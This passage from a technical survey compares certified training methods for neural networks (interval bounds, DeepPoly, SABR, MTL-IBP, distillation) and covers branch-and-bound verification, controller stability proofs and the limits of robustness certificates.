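| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN3 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% | 41.14% |
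| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN5 | 45.36% | 53.16% | – | 54.91% |
| MNIST, 0.3, CNN3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3, CNN5 | 87.71% | – | – | 87.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN3 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN5 | 29.12% | – | – | 25.25% |

Smoothed DeepPoly does better than IBP in all four small regions and worse in all four large ones. Smoothing accounts for only part of the advantage in small regions. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255 and CNN5, DeepPoly without smoothing was already 7.8 points ahead of IBP, and smoothing with RGS added another 1.75.

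Another possible explanation for the PGPE results is the choice of starting networks. Balauca and colleagues started these runs from PGD-trained networks because PGPE is slow. In a separate MNIST test, the starting network already had a verified share of 94.02%, and 304 GPU-hours of PGPE raised it to 94.19%. IBP bounds are extremely loose on PGD-trained networks, so IBP had a much worse start than DeepPoly. This may be why PGPE made IBP worse in every setting (for example, from 91.23% to 87.02% on MNIST with ε = 0.1).

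PGPE also makes it possible to train with α-CROWN, which adjusts the lower slopes to tighten the bound. On a network of 1,100 weights, this gave 85.15%, compared with 85.00% for DeepPoly. The experiment used only one adjustment step to save time. That step left every slope at 0 or 1, so it could not have found a value like the 0.48 that helps on the spike.

RGS is harder to reconcile with the theory, because averaging gradients does not smooth out a jump. In the one-weight example, the gradient of the bound is 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right. At w = 0 their average is 0.5, which still points towards larger w. The true gradient of the smoothed bound is negative there for small σ, and would lead training back to the side where the bound is 1. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not recover the smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous. Its gains may come from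 smoothing small bumps, in which case sensitivity matters more than discontinuity.

Neither flaw explains why DeepPoly falls behind in large regions. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large regions leave many more units unstable, which makes verification much harder, and that IBP training limits the number of unstable units while DeepPoly training does not. Their results support this explanation. When they continued training from IBP-trained weights with smoothed DeepPoly, CNN5 reached 88.69% on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and 29.25% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, slightly above IBP in both cases. Their explanation also fits the finding from the previous section that IBP training changes the network until its interval bounds are nearly exact.

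### Equal networks and equal compute

Recent papers still describe the paradox as a fact. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) write in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training on tighter relaxations consistently gives worse results than IBP, though "consistently" is too strong given the CNN5 results at small ε. De Palma calls IBP the method of choice for certified training because it is easy to optimise. Both rely on earlier work for these claims.

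Those results compare the methods on equal networks, but the methods need very different amounts of compute. On CIFAR-10, IBP trained CNN5 in about one hour on one GPU. Smoothed DeepPoly took 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 GPU-hours for the full 160 epochs. Without smoothing, it would take about half that.

An engineer with 350 GPU-hours could train a much larger network with intervals. CNN7, which has 61 times as many weights as CNN5, reached 55.99% with plain IBP at ε = 2/255, slightly more than the 54.91% of smoothed DeepPoly on CNN5. DeepPoly reached 59.34% on a wider CNN5, but that run took about 700 hours on faster GPUs. MTL-IBP, which adds counterexamples to the interval loss, reached 63.24% on CNN7. Balauca and colleagues judged that DeepPoly needed too much compute to run on CNN7. They do not give CNN7's training time, so these results are not a strict comparison at equal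 compute, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made one.

Kaulen and colleagues came closest to an equal-compute comparison in 2026 by giving each method the same tuning budget, which equalises the number of configurations tried but not the GPU time. They compared only methods that use interval bounds, including CROWN-IBP. The best results came from MTL-IBP and SABR, which both combine intervals with a search for counterexamples. The study also found that many published configurations were poorly tuned, so small differences between relaxations in older papers may reflect tuning. On current evidence, tighter bounds can train better networks of the same size when the region is small, but intervals are probably still the better use of a fixed amount of compute.

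## Losses that combine counterexamples with bounds

Interval bounds produce networks that are easy to verify but less accurate, and counterexamples produce more accurate networks that resist proof. The most successful recent methods train on both, starting from an ordering that holds for every training example:

attack loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ bound loss.

The attack loss is the prediction loss at x̂, the worst input that PGD finds in the region. The bound loss is the prediction loss at the worst-case outputs from IBP. The true worst-case loss lies between these two losses but is slow to compute, while both of them are fast, so the combined methods train on a value between them.

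### Small boxes and split networks

Müller and colleagues introduced SABR in 2023. It applies interval bounds to a small box around a counterexample instead of the whole region. If each pixel can change by up to ε, SABR picks a smaller radius τ and works in three steps:

1. Search with PGD for the worst input x̂ whose pixels differ from the training image by at most ε − τ.
2. Draw a box of radius τ around x̂. The margin left in step 1 keeps this box inside the region.
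3. Pass the box through the network with IBP and train on the resulting bound loss.

With τ = 0 this is PGD training, and with τ = ε it is IBP training. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, write the SABR loss as

max over x′ within ε − τ of x of (IBP loss on the box of radius τ around x′)

and add that it is not sound. The formula itself actually is sound, because every input in the region lies in at least one of the small boxes, and the maximum covers them all. The search makes the method unsound, since it returns a single box and ignores the rest.

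TAPS, also from 2023, splits the network between two layers. IBP passes the region through the first part, which gives a box of possible values for the units at the split. For each class, PGD then searches that box for the values that give the worst output. The resulting estimate of the worst-case loss is pushed up because the box contains values that no input in the region produces, and pushed down because PGD may miss the worst point. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) explains that these two errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

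TAPS takes more computation than SABR because it runs separate searches. Melis and colleagues estimate that SABR with M search steps takes M + 2 units of computation per example, where one unit is a forward and backward pass. With 8 steps, that is 10 units. Their formula for TAPS gives 46 units for 8 steps, 10 classes and a network split halfway through its computation.

### Mixing the two ends

In 2024, De Palma and colleagues proposed losses with an explicit weight α between 0 and 1. For each wrong label i, let vᵢ be its score minus the right label's score at x̂, and let uᵢ be IBP's upper limit on that difference over the region. The cross-entropy is L(v) = ln(1 + Σ exp(vᵢ)). Three of their losses are:

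- CC-IBP, which mixes the score differences first: L((1 − α)·v + α·u)
- MTL-IBP, which mixes the losses: (1 − α)·L(v) + α·L(u)
- Exp-IBP, which takes a weighted geometric mean of the losses: L(v)^(1 − α) · L(u)^α

Each mixed loss equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the bound loss at α = 1. Suppose the attack loss is 0.2, the bound loss is 3.0 and the true worst-case loss is 0.5. The linear mix equals the true worst-case loss when 0.2·(1 − α) + 3.0·α = 0.5, which gives α = 0.3/2.8 ≈ 0.107. The geometric mix equals it at α = ln(0.5/0.2)/ln(3.0/0.2) ≈ 0.338.

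| Loss | Value at α = 0.107 | Weight that makes it exact |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 0.50 | 0.107 |
| CC-IBP, with two labels | 0.31 | 0.241 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.27 | 0.338 |

De Palma calls a loss expressive if it has these two end values and rises continuously from one to the other as α grows. Such a loss always has an exact weight, because it starts at or below the true loss and ends at or above it, so by continuity it must equal the true loss at some α. SABR is expressive too, with the size of the small box in place of α.

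But the exact weight differs between inputs. Take a second input with the same attack and bound losses but a true loss of 2.0. MTL-IBP with α = 0.107 gives 0.5 again, which is far too low, and the exact weight is 0.643. On a third input with the same two losses, the attack may have found the true worst case. The true loss is then 0.2, and 0.5 is too high. With α fixed, the mix depends only on the attack and bound losses, so it is the same for all three inputs. Finding the right weight for an input would require its true loss, which could then be used directly instead of the mix.

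The mixed loss is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true loss. However, the input x̂ may still be a counterexample, and a bound loss below ln 2 proves the property for that region.

Even the ordering can fail in practice. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, MTL-IBP searches a larger region than the one it is meant to protect, so its attack loss can exceed the true worst-case loss. In the same setting, SABR shrinks the intervals by a constant factor at every ReLU, so its bound may not hold even for x̂. This is one of the settings where both methods do best, so the theory of exact weights can't fully explain their success.

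### The spike network again

On the spike network, the true worst-case violation is 0.5 and the IBP bound is 47.5. The next table shows how the estimates depend on where the search ends. SABR uses a box of radius 0.005, and the last column mixes the violation scores as in CC-IBP, with α = 0.01.

| Search ends at | Attack | SABR | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, left of the spike | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.02 |
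| 0.52, the peak | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.7, right of the spike | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.02 |

SABR gets the right value in the last row by accident, because the dependency problem inflates the bound on a small box where the true violation score is −0.5. The mixed score is too low in two rows and too high in the other. Its advantage over PGD is that it always gives a gradient, because the loss includes 1% of the IBP bound even when the search ends on a flat part.

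TAPS with a split after the hidden layer returns 47.5, the same as IBP, because the rest of the network is linear and the search easily reaches the worst corner of the box. On the two-layer version of the spike, IBP is exact but TAPS can miss the worst case. If the split comes after the inner units, only 0.08% of the points in their box have a nonzero gradient for the search to follow. Searches that start anywhere else return −0.5.

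### How much tuning explains

Papers on certified training have often copied results for competing methods from earlier publications, although the verifiers and training schedules differed. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues implemented the main methods in a single library, tuned each one and checked every network with the same verifier. They also corrected batch normalisation mistakes in earlier code. In some of that code, the normalisation statistics changed partway through a training step, so different parts of a loss were computed with slightly different networks.

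In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues retuned four of the methods, with 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark. An optimiser jointly chose up to about 16 settings, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the weight on the bound. It searched for a range of trade-offs between standard accuracy (on unmodified images) and verified satisfaction, rather than a single best network.

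The table shows verified satisfaction from the original papers, CTBENCH and the 2026 study, in that order. For the 2026 study, it uses whichever of each method's two published configurations has the higher verified satisfaction. All results use CNN7, the usual seven-layer network, except the original CROWN-IBP result on CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
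|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85 → 55.99 → 55.99% | 34.97 → 35.28 → 35.35% | 17.87 → 19.82 → 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97 → 57.11 → 60.94% | 33.38 → 32.59 → 34.41% | 17.93 → 22.14 → 22.20% |
| SABR | 62.84 → 63.61 → 64.44% | 35.13 → 35.34 → 34.96% | 20.46 → 20.96 → 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24 → 64.41 → 64.54% | 35.44 → 35.41 → 35.27% | 26.09 → 27.73 → 30.67% |

Tuning explains much, but not all, of the old ranking. MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 shrank from 9.3 points to 3.6, and its lead over SABR on Tiny ImageNet shrank from 5.6 points to 1.8. Its lead over plain IBP probably does come from the method, since it barely changed on Tiny ImageNet and fell only from 10.4 points to 8.6 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

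At 8/255, all four methods are within one point of each other in verified accuracy, with IBP slightly ahead. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as noise, because that was the largest standard deviation they saw across three random seeds. The combined losses keep more standard accuracy (54.18% for MTL-IBP and 50.98% for IBP in these configurations), but other IBP configurations narrow that gap, and one reaches 52.59% standard accuracy with 35.09% verified accuracy.

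The absolute figures are probably too high. The 2026 study chose settings by their results on the test set, as is common in this field, so that its results would be comparable. When the optimiser used held-out training images instead, all the trade-offs at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 got worse. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Part of the drop may instead come from training on fewer images, since a fifth of the training set was held out.

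### Learning from a robust teacher

Two other papers from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same design already trained on counterexamples. Such a network has useful internal features even though a verifier can prove little about it. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma's teacher classified 88.2% of test images correctly, but the verifier proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500.

CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss when the student's features, the values that enter the last layer, differ from the teacher's. For each feature, the method mixes the student's value at x̂ with its IBP limits, using the same α as the main loss. This gives an interval, and the penalty is the larger squared distance from the teacher's value to either end.

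Averaged over six runs, the teacher raised standard accuracy by 1.8 points and verified satisfaction by 0.9 points at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet the gains were 2.6 and 1.2 points, and on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels they were 2.2 and 0.6 points. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, only standard accuracy clearly improved, by 1.1 points.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher in place of the attack loss:

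(1 − α)·KL(teacher's probabilities at x, student's probabilities at x̂) + α·(bound loss).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. An ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the gap between the right label's score and the others grows, whereas the KL term is lowest at a finite gap. If the teacher gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the student's scores for them should differ by ln 9, or about 2.2.

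The KL term can exceed the true loss, so it is not a lower bound on it. Suppose there are two labels, and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 60%, while the student gives it 99% at x̂. The KL term is then 1.18, but the student's loss at x̂ is 0.01. If x̂ is the worst input and the bound loss is 0.05, every weighted average of the KL term and the bound loss is at least 0.05, so no weight between 0 and 1 gives the true loss. AD-CERT therefore does not meet the definition of an expressive loss, but it performs at least as well as most losses that do.

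The table shows standard accuracy followed by verified satisfaction. The PGD figures are from CTBENCH, and those for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are from the same 2026 configurations as above.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% / about 0% | 78.71% / about 0% | 46.78% / about 0% |
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
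| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

(In CTBENCH, the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each for the PGD networks, which is the basis for "about 0%".)

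Melis and colleagues claim that AD-CERT achieves the best verified results for ReLU networks on all their benchmarks. However, it trails the re-tuned MTL-IBP by 2.5 points on Tiny ImageNet, and its leads on CIFAR-10 are close to the noise. They had compared AD-CERT with CTBENCH's lower figures. The studies also used different verifiers and time limits, which makes small differences even less reliable.

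Melis and colleagues' comparison of AD-CERT with CC-Dist illustrates how much tuning matters. They report that AD-CERT verifies up to 5.40 points more in a unified setup, where their own run of CC-Dist reached 59.80% at 2/255. De Palma had reported an average of 64.43% for CC-Dist, which would reduce the lead to less than a point. The unified setup used the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that tuning CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap.

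Better losses may not be enough when the allowed input changes are larger. At 8/255, SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches 40.39% verified satisfaction, higher than any ReLU network in the table, with 54.84% standard accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations for input changes this large. At 2/255, SortNet's verified satisfaction is only 56.94%, well below that of networks trained with the combined losses.

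The combined losses take longer to train than IBP, though the increase is less than one would expect from the search steps alone. In the 2026 tuning study, the full set of runs at 2/255 took 96 hours with IBP, 227 with SABR, 237 with MTL-IBP and 318 with CROWN-IBP. AD-CERT adds one forward pass through the teacher to each training step. Excluding the time to train the teacher, it took 7.4 hours at 2/255 on part of an A100 GPU, and about 25 hours on Tiny ImageNet.

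### Less regularisation, or a harder proof

The usual explanation for the success of these losses is that they regularise less. A small box or a small weight on the bound eases the pressure to keep intervals narrow, and that pressure greatly reduces the accuracy of IBP-trained networks.

The best weights fit this explanation. For AD-CERT, the best α is 0.01 at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Tiny ImageNet, but 0.5 at 8/255. With half the weight on the bound, the loss is much closer to plain IBP, which may be why the methods differ so little there. Even a weight of 0.01 can matter, since a bound loss of 50 would add 0.5 to the total. When Melis and colleagues lowered α on Tiny ImageNet from 0.05 to 0.0005, standard accuracy and attacked satisfaction rose. Verified satisfaction also rose at first, then fell sharply.

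But less regularisation may not be the whole explanation. The loss Gowal and colleagues used for IBP training already mixes the bound loss with the loss at the unmodified image, which is also a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The 2026 study tuned the weight κ on the unmodified image and found that IBP benefits from larger values than earlier work used. MTL-IBP still verified 8.6 points more than IBP at 2/255, so using a counterexample instead of the unmodified image seems to help. However, the optimiser could set κ anywhere between 0 and 1 and may have tested few values as extreme as 0.99, which would correspond to an α of 0.01.

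A closer estimate of the true loss cannot fully explain the gains either. In CTBENCH, the PGD network at 2/255 had an attacked satisfaction of 72.41%, higher than that of any combined method. If strong attacks come close to the true worst case, this network was also the most robust. Yet almost none of its regions could be verified. The bound term keeps the network simple enough to verify, while a perfect estimate of the worst-case loss might not.

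Critics can object that the combined losses leave more work to the verifier. The strongest evidence for this is a side experiment in which Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with the original papers' settings and ran only a fast check with CROWN. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last column gives the average time per image with a complete verifier, measured instead on the tuned networks from the main study.

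| Training | Standard accuracy | Verified by CROWN alone | Seconds per image, complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 7.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 53.97% | 27.1 |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 52.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 47.4 |

With the fast check, IBP scores higher than both combined losses. The original papers reported 62.84% for SABR and 63.24% for MTL-IBP, so more than 10 points of their verified satisfaction depend on the slower verifier, which uses branch and bound to split hard cases into easier ones. For AD-CERT, verification at 2/255 took about 72 hours, almost ten times as long as training.

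Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to aim for networks that take little computation to verify. They found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 left the trade-offs on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged. They say this reduced the computation more than tenfold, but their total for MTL-IBP fell from 1,311 hours to 208, a factor of about six.

The objection doesn't cancel out the gains, because even with CROWN alone, MTL-IBP has almost 13 points more standard accuracy than IBP and only 3 points less verified satisfaction. Its settings were also chosen for a complete verifier, so tuning them for CROWN might close the gap in verified satisfaction. A few days of complete verification is reasonable for an engineer who needs to verify a fixed network once on a fixed set of regions. Complete verification would be too slow for a system that has to prove robustness around each new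 input before acting on it, and it may become impractical for much larger networks.

### Beyond small pixel changes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a single property of image classifiers, that the right label scores highest when each pixel changes slightly. Most of it comes from one network design and three data sets. Xu and Singh use the SABR loss to keep networks verifiable after compression, but they too study robustness to small input changes.

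In principle, the same mix works for any property with a violation score. A search gives the score at x̂, interval bounds give an upper limit on the score over the region, and α weights the two. But the combined losses most clearly outperform IBP when the regions are small. The box for the ACAS Xu "clear of conflict" property covers a large part of the sensors' range. If the results at 8/255 carry over, a combined loss might do little better than plain IBP on a box that wide, unless the program first splits it into smaller pieces.

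## What may be claimed after training

Any claim about a trained network has to rest on a check of the finished network, with its weights fixed, because the training loss alone does not show whether the property holds. A network trained on random samples may obey the property everywhere, and a verifier may be able to prove it. Training on sound bounds may still produce a network that fails, if training stopped before the bounds were low enough.

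| Result for a fixed network | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Fresh random inputs from one region all pass | with a stated confidence, the property fails on less than a stated share of that region |
| An attack finds no counterexample | this attack, with these settings, found none |
| An attack finds a counterexample | the property fails at that input |
| A sound bound on the violation score is at most 0 | the property holds at every input in that region, for those weights |

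A training loss made of sound bounds can itself prove a property, but its average proves less than the individual losses do. For a classifier, a bound loss below ln 2 on a region proves the property for that region. If the bound loss averages 0.1 over the training images, at most 0.1/ln 2 of them, or about 14%, can have a loss of ln 2 or more, so the property holds in at least 85% of the training regions. The average does not identify the other regions, and the argument fails if the weights changed while the average was being computed. The proof also no longer applies if the network is later fine-tuned or compressed.

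### One fixed region or many

The ACAS Xu box for "clear of conflict" is the same on every flight. If the sensors cannot report values outside its limits, every future input the property applies to lies in the box. One proof then shows that the property holds for all of these inputs until the network is changed.

For an image classifier, a robustness proof for 10,000 test images covers 10,000 small boxes, one around each image. A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them, so the network could still be fragile around it even if it is robust in every box.

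The test regions support a statistical claim if they come from a random sample of the images that the network will meet and nobody used them for training or tuning. If a verifier proves the property for 64% of 10,000 such regions, the share it could prove among new regions is also about 64%, give or take one percentage point at 95% confidence. This doesn't show which new images are safe, so an engineer has to run the verifier on each one to find out.

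### Bound, split, repeat

A single bound over a large region is usually too loose to prove anything. Complete verifiers tighten it with branch and bound:

1. Put the whole region on a list.
2. Take a piece from the list and compute a sound upper bound on the violation score there. If the bound is at most 0, discard the piece.
3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the piece. If one violates the property, stop and report it.
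4. If none does, split the piece and put the parts back on the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds throughout the region, because every input lies in a piece that passed.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes each entry on the list as a set of inputs and a set of units whose states are fixed. The program can therefore split an entry by cutting the box along one input coordinate, or by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases for an unstable ReLU, as in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026). Neither the "on" case nor the "off" case needs a relaxation for that unit.

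The table shows upper bounds on the output of the spike network after cuts at 0.50 and 0.54.

| Piece | True maximum | Linear relaxation | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.54 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.54 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 46 |

In the outer pieces every unit is either always on or always off, so the linear calculation is exact. In the middle piece only the second unit is unstable, and the bound is t − 2λ(t − 1), where λ is the slope of the lower line. With λ = 0.5 this equals 1 for every t. CROWN's usual rule would choose λ = 0 and give 2. Interval arithmetic still cannot cancel the three units on the right, which is why it gives 46.

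The limit is 0.5, so the middle piece stays on the list until the program tries its midpoint, 0.52, and finds a counterexample. If training then halved the output weights, the linear bounds on the three pieces would be 0, 0.5 and 0, which would prove the property.

The best place to cut is not known in advance. To prove the weaker property f(x) ≤ 1 on the original network, repeated halving with the best slopes needs six pieces. Splitting on the middle unit, which cuts the input at 0.52, needs only two, because the linear bound is exactly 1 on both sides. Interval bounds can never prove f(x) ≤ 1, however small the pieces, because any piece that extends to the right from the peak gets an upper bound above 1. Splitting with loose bounds works only if there is some margin between the network's true maximum and the limit to be proved.

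### Why the number of pieces explodes

Halving a box once along each of its d input dimensions produces 2ᵈ pieces. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, four rounds produce 16⁵ pieces, or about a million. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, a single round produces about 10²³⁶. This is why verifiers usually split inputs for small controllers and units for image classifiers, although splitting units is also exponential in the worst case.

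Verification programs rarely need the full number of pieces, because they split only the pieces they fail to verify. De Palma notes that complete verifiers tend to use tighter bounds than IBP. A tighter bound takes longer to compute on each piece but can make a whole branch of further splits unnecessary.

Faster hardware helps less than one might expect. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. But halving every piece fifteen times already produces 32,768 pieces, and with five inputs that is only three halvings per coordinate. A faster verifier can still settle cases near the limit. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) generates code specialised to one network and reuses it for every piece. On 80 stability properties of a quadrotor controller, this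 proved some that the same splitting procedure had left unresolved with a slower library.

Other papers reduce the number of pieces or the computation each one needs. *BernBRS* (2026) splits p units jointly into at most 2p + 1 pieces, whereas dividing each unit separately into a low, a middle and a high range would give 3ᵖ. The smaller count would fit a program that divides the second unit only where the first is in its middle range, and so on. Ten units then give at most 21 pieces instead of 59,049, although the outer pieces are large and may need more splitting. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses facts already proved, since a combination of unit states that is impossible in a box is also impossible in every smaller box inside it.

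### Splitting while the network is still learning

Branch and bound can also run during training, so that the network adapts to bounds on small pieces instead of loose bounds on the whole region. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, short for abstraction refinement-guided training, did this for properties of the whole ACAS Xu system. Their program keeps a list of boxes that together cover the region. In each round it does the following:

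1. It bounds the outputs on every box with DeepPoly and measures how far the worst output within those bounds is from meeting the condition.
2. It adds up these distances and the prediction loss, and updates the weights to lower the total.
3. It takes up to 200 boxes with the largest distances and halves each one. It cuts along the coordinate where the box's width times the gradient of the loss is largest.

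When the sum of the distances reaches 0, the network provably has the property. For ACAS Xu, the program also split the region into up to 5,000 boxes before updating the weights.

Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 violated at least one of their safety properties. The original training data are not public, so Lin and colleagues drew 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs at random and labelled them with the original networks. They also tested the method on a six-input network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. This network has 500 properties, each covering a margin around one data point.

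| Task | Splitting | Proved | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe ACAS Xu networks | yes | 100% | 96.10% |
| | no | 94.44% | 94.45% |
| 9 safe ACAS Xu networks | yes | 100% | 96.25% |
| | no | 88.89% | 94.29% |
| 500 collision properties | yes | 481 | 96.83% |
| | no | 420 | 86.3% |

Splitting took little extra time. An average ACAS Xu network took 69 seconds with splitting and 58 without, and the collision network took 583 seconds with it and 419 without. Lin and colleagues also tried training eight of the ACAS Xu networks on counterexamples from an external verifier, but most of the properties still failed after 20 epochs.

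Accuracy on ACAS Xu means agreement with the original networks, so some disagreements with the 36 unsafe networks may be corrections. The nine safe networks give a fairer measure, and ART changed almost 4% of their advisories. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports an accuracy loss of nearly six points for ART, with averages of 94.4% and 94.3% for the two groups. Those averages are within 0.05 points of ART's results without splitting, so the later paper may have used the wrong rows of ART's results table.

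### Controllers that provably settle

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to controllers that must bring a system to rest, such as making a quadrotor hover. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which acts like a measure of energy and is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers V by at least a fixed fraction, the system converges to the target.

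Their method, CT-BaB, trains one network as the controller and another as V. The property must hold for every state x in a box B:

V(x) < ρ  →  V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and the next state is in B.

The states with V(x) < ρ form the region of attraction, from which the system provably reaches the target. Training starts by dividing a wide region into a grid of boxes. After each epoch, the program halves every box whose linear bound is still positive, along the coordinate that gives the lowest total loss. The combined loss includes both the linear bound for each box and the violation at the worst point that PGD finds in it.

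The table compares CT-BaB with an earlier method by Yang and colleagues, which trained on counterexamples. The last column is the volume of CT-BaB's region of attraction divided by the volume of B.

| System | Inputs | Training time | Boxes, start → end | Verification, earlier → CT-BaB | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1.7 min | 58,080 → 68,686 | 33 s → 1.8 s | 88% |
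| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 1.5 h | 46,336 → 29.0 million | 1.1 h → 49 s | 1.0% |
| Same, from measurements only | 8 | 2.0 h | 44,032 → 20.4 million | 8.9 h → 0.8 h | 0.1% |

In the last row, the controller must estimate the quadrotor's state, and the eight inputs include the estimation errors. The region of attraction is 164 times larger than with the earlier method, which in eight dimensions makes it less than twice as wide in each direction. It fills only about a thousandth of the box, partly because even an ellipsoid that touches every side of an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it. On the rest of the box, the formula holds only because its "if" part is false.

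When training ended on this system, 94% of the boxes had passed, so the loss had not proved the property. The verifier α,β-CROWN completed the proof in 0.8 hours, starting from the boxes that training had produced and visiting another 2.7 billion pieces. When it started from the whole of B instead, it had not finished after 12 hours.

Shi and colleagues tested nothing above eight inputs and warn that verification may become impossible in higher dimensions. They suggest splitting on units during training as well. More recent work has found other ways around the number of pieces:

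- *Training with Hard Constraints* splits only the cells with the largest violations and regularly merges neighbouring cells. Even so, it reaches a practical limit at about five dimensions. For systems with ten or more, it trains only the last layer on sampled states, which makes the problem a linear program and allows very large samples. The guarantee is then only statistical, as with random sampling.
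- *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) relies on bound propagation because exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces. It trains a controller together with a measure of distance in which any two paths of the system draw closer over time.

### Where a correct proof can mislead

A proof concerns a mathematical function, which the computer running the network only approximates. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Subtracting first gives 1. A network could contain such a sum and multiply the result by a large weight, and its output would then depend on the order in which the hardware performs the operations.

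*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that verifiers usually assume exact real arithmetic and that rounding can invalidate their guarantees. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that accounting for rounding in the verifier's own calculations is not enough, because bounds on a network's exact output may not hold for the output the deployed network computes. Their networks, built to exploit the order and precision of the operations, misled every verifier they tested.

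These networks were designed to deceive, so they don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. The risk is probably greatest when a bound is very close to 0 or when somebody else supplied the weights. A safety margin helps only if it exceeds the rounding error. Szász and colleagues argue that covering real deployments takes much more computation. The 2020 paper suggests quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

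The region may also leave out the changes that pose the real threat. A box that lets each pixel change by 0.1 does not include an image in which one pixel turns from black to white, or an image shifted slightly to the left. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for converting a guarantee from one measure of distance to another. For example, if a proof covers every change of Euclidean length at most 1 to a 784-pixel image, changing every pixel by 1/28, or about 0.036, reaches that limit, so an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.04 can leave the region.

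Finally, the formula may not express what the engineer wanted. The Lyapunov property above becomes trivially true if training makes V large almost everywhere, because the region of attraction then shrinks to almost nothing. CT-BaB needs an extra loss term to prevent this. A formula can also be too strict. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports that experts on ACAS Xu judged the counterexamples it had found for one network to be borderline cases of little interest.

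### Whether certificates make a classifier secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same within some distance of the received image, but not that the label is right. A deployed system can't check the label, because it doesn't have the true labels that researchers have for their test images. An attacked image can also be certified with the wrong label, and a classifier that gives every image the same label would have a certificate for every image.

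They also warn that certificates can help an attacker, who learns at least how far away any change of label must be and can skip closer inputs. They advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The point about attacked images is correct, but it has a limit. An attacked image can have a certificate for a label that the attack caused only if the attacker moved the image further than the certified radius. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the received image has a certificate of radius ε or more. The original image then lies inside the certified region, so the label would be the same with or without the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker's limit is known and the certificate covers it, so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can know that limit.

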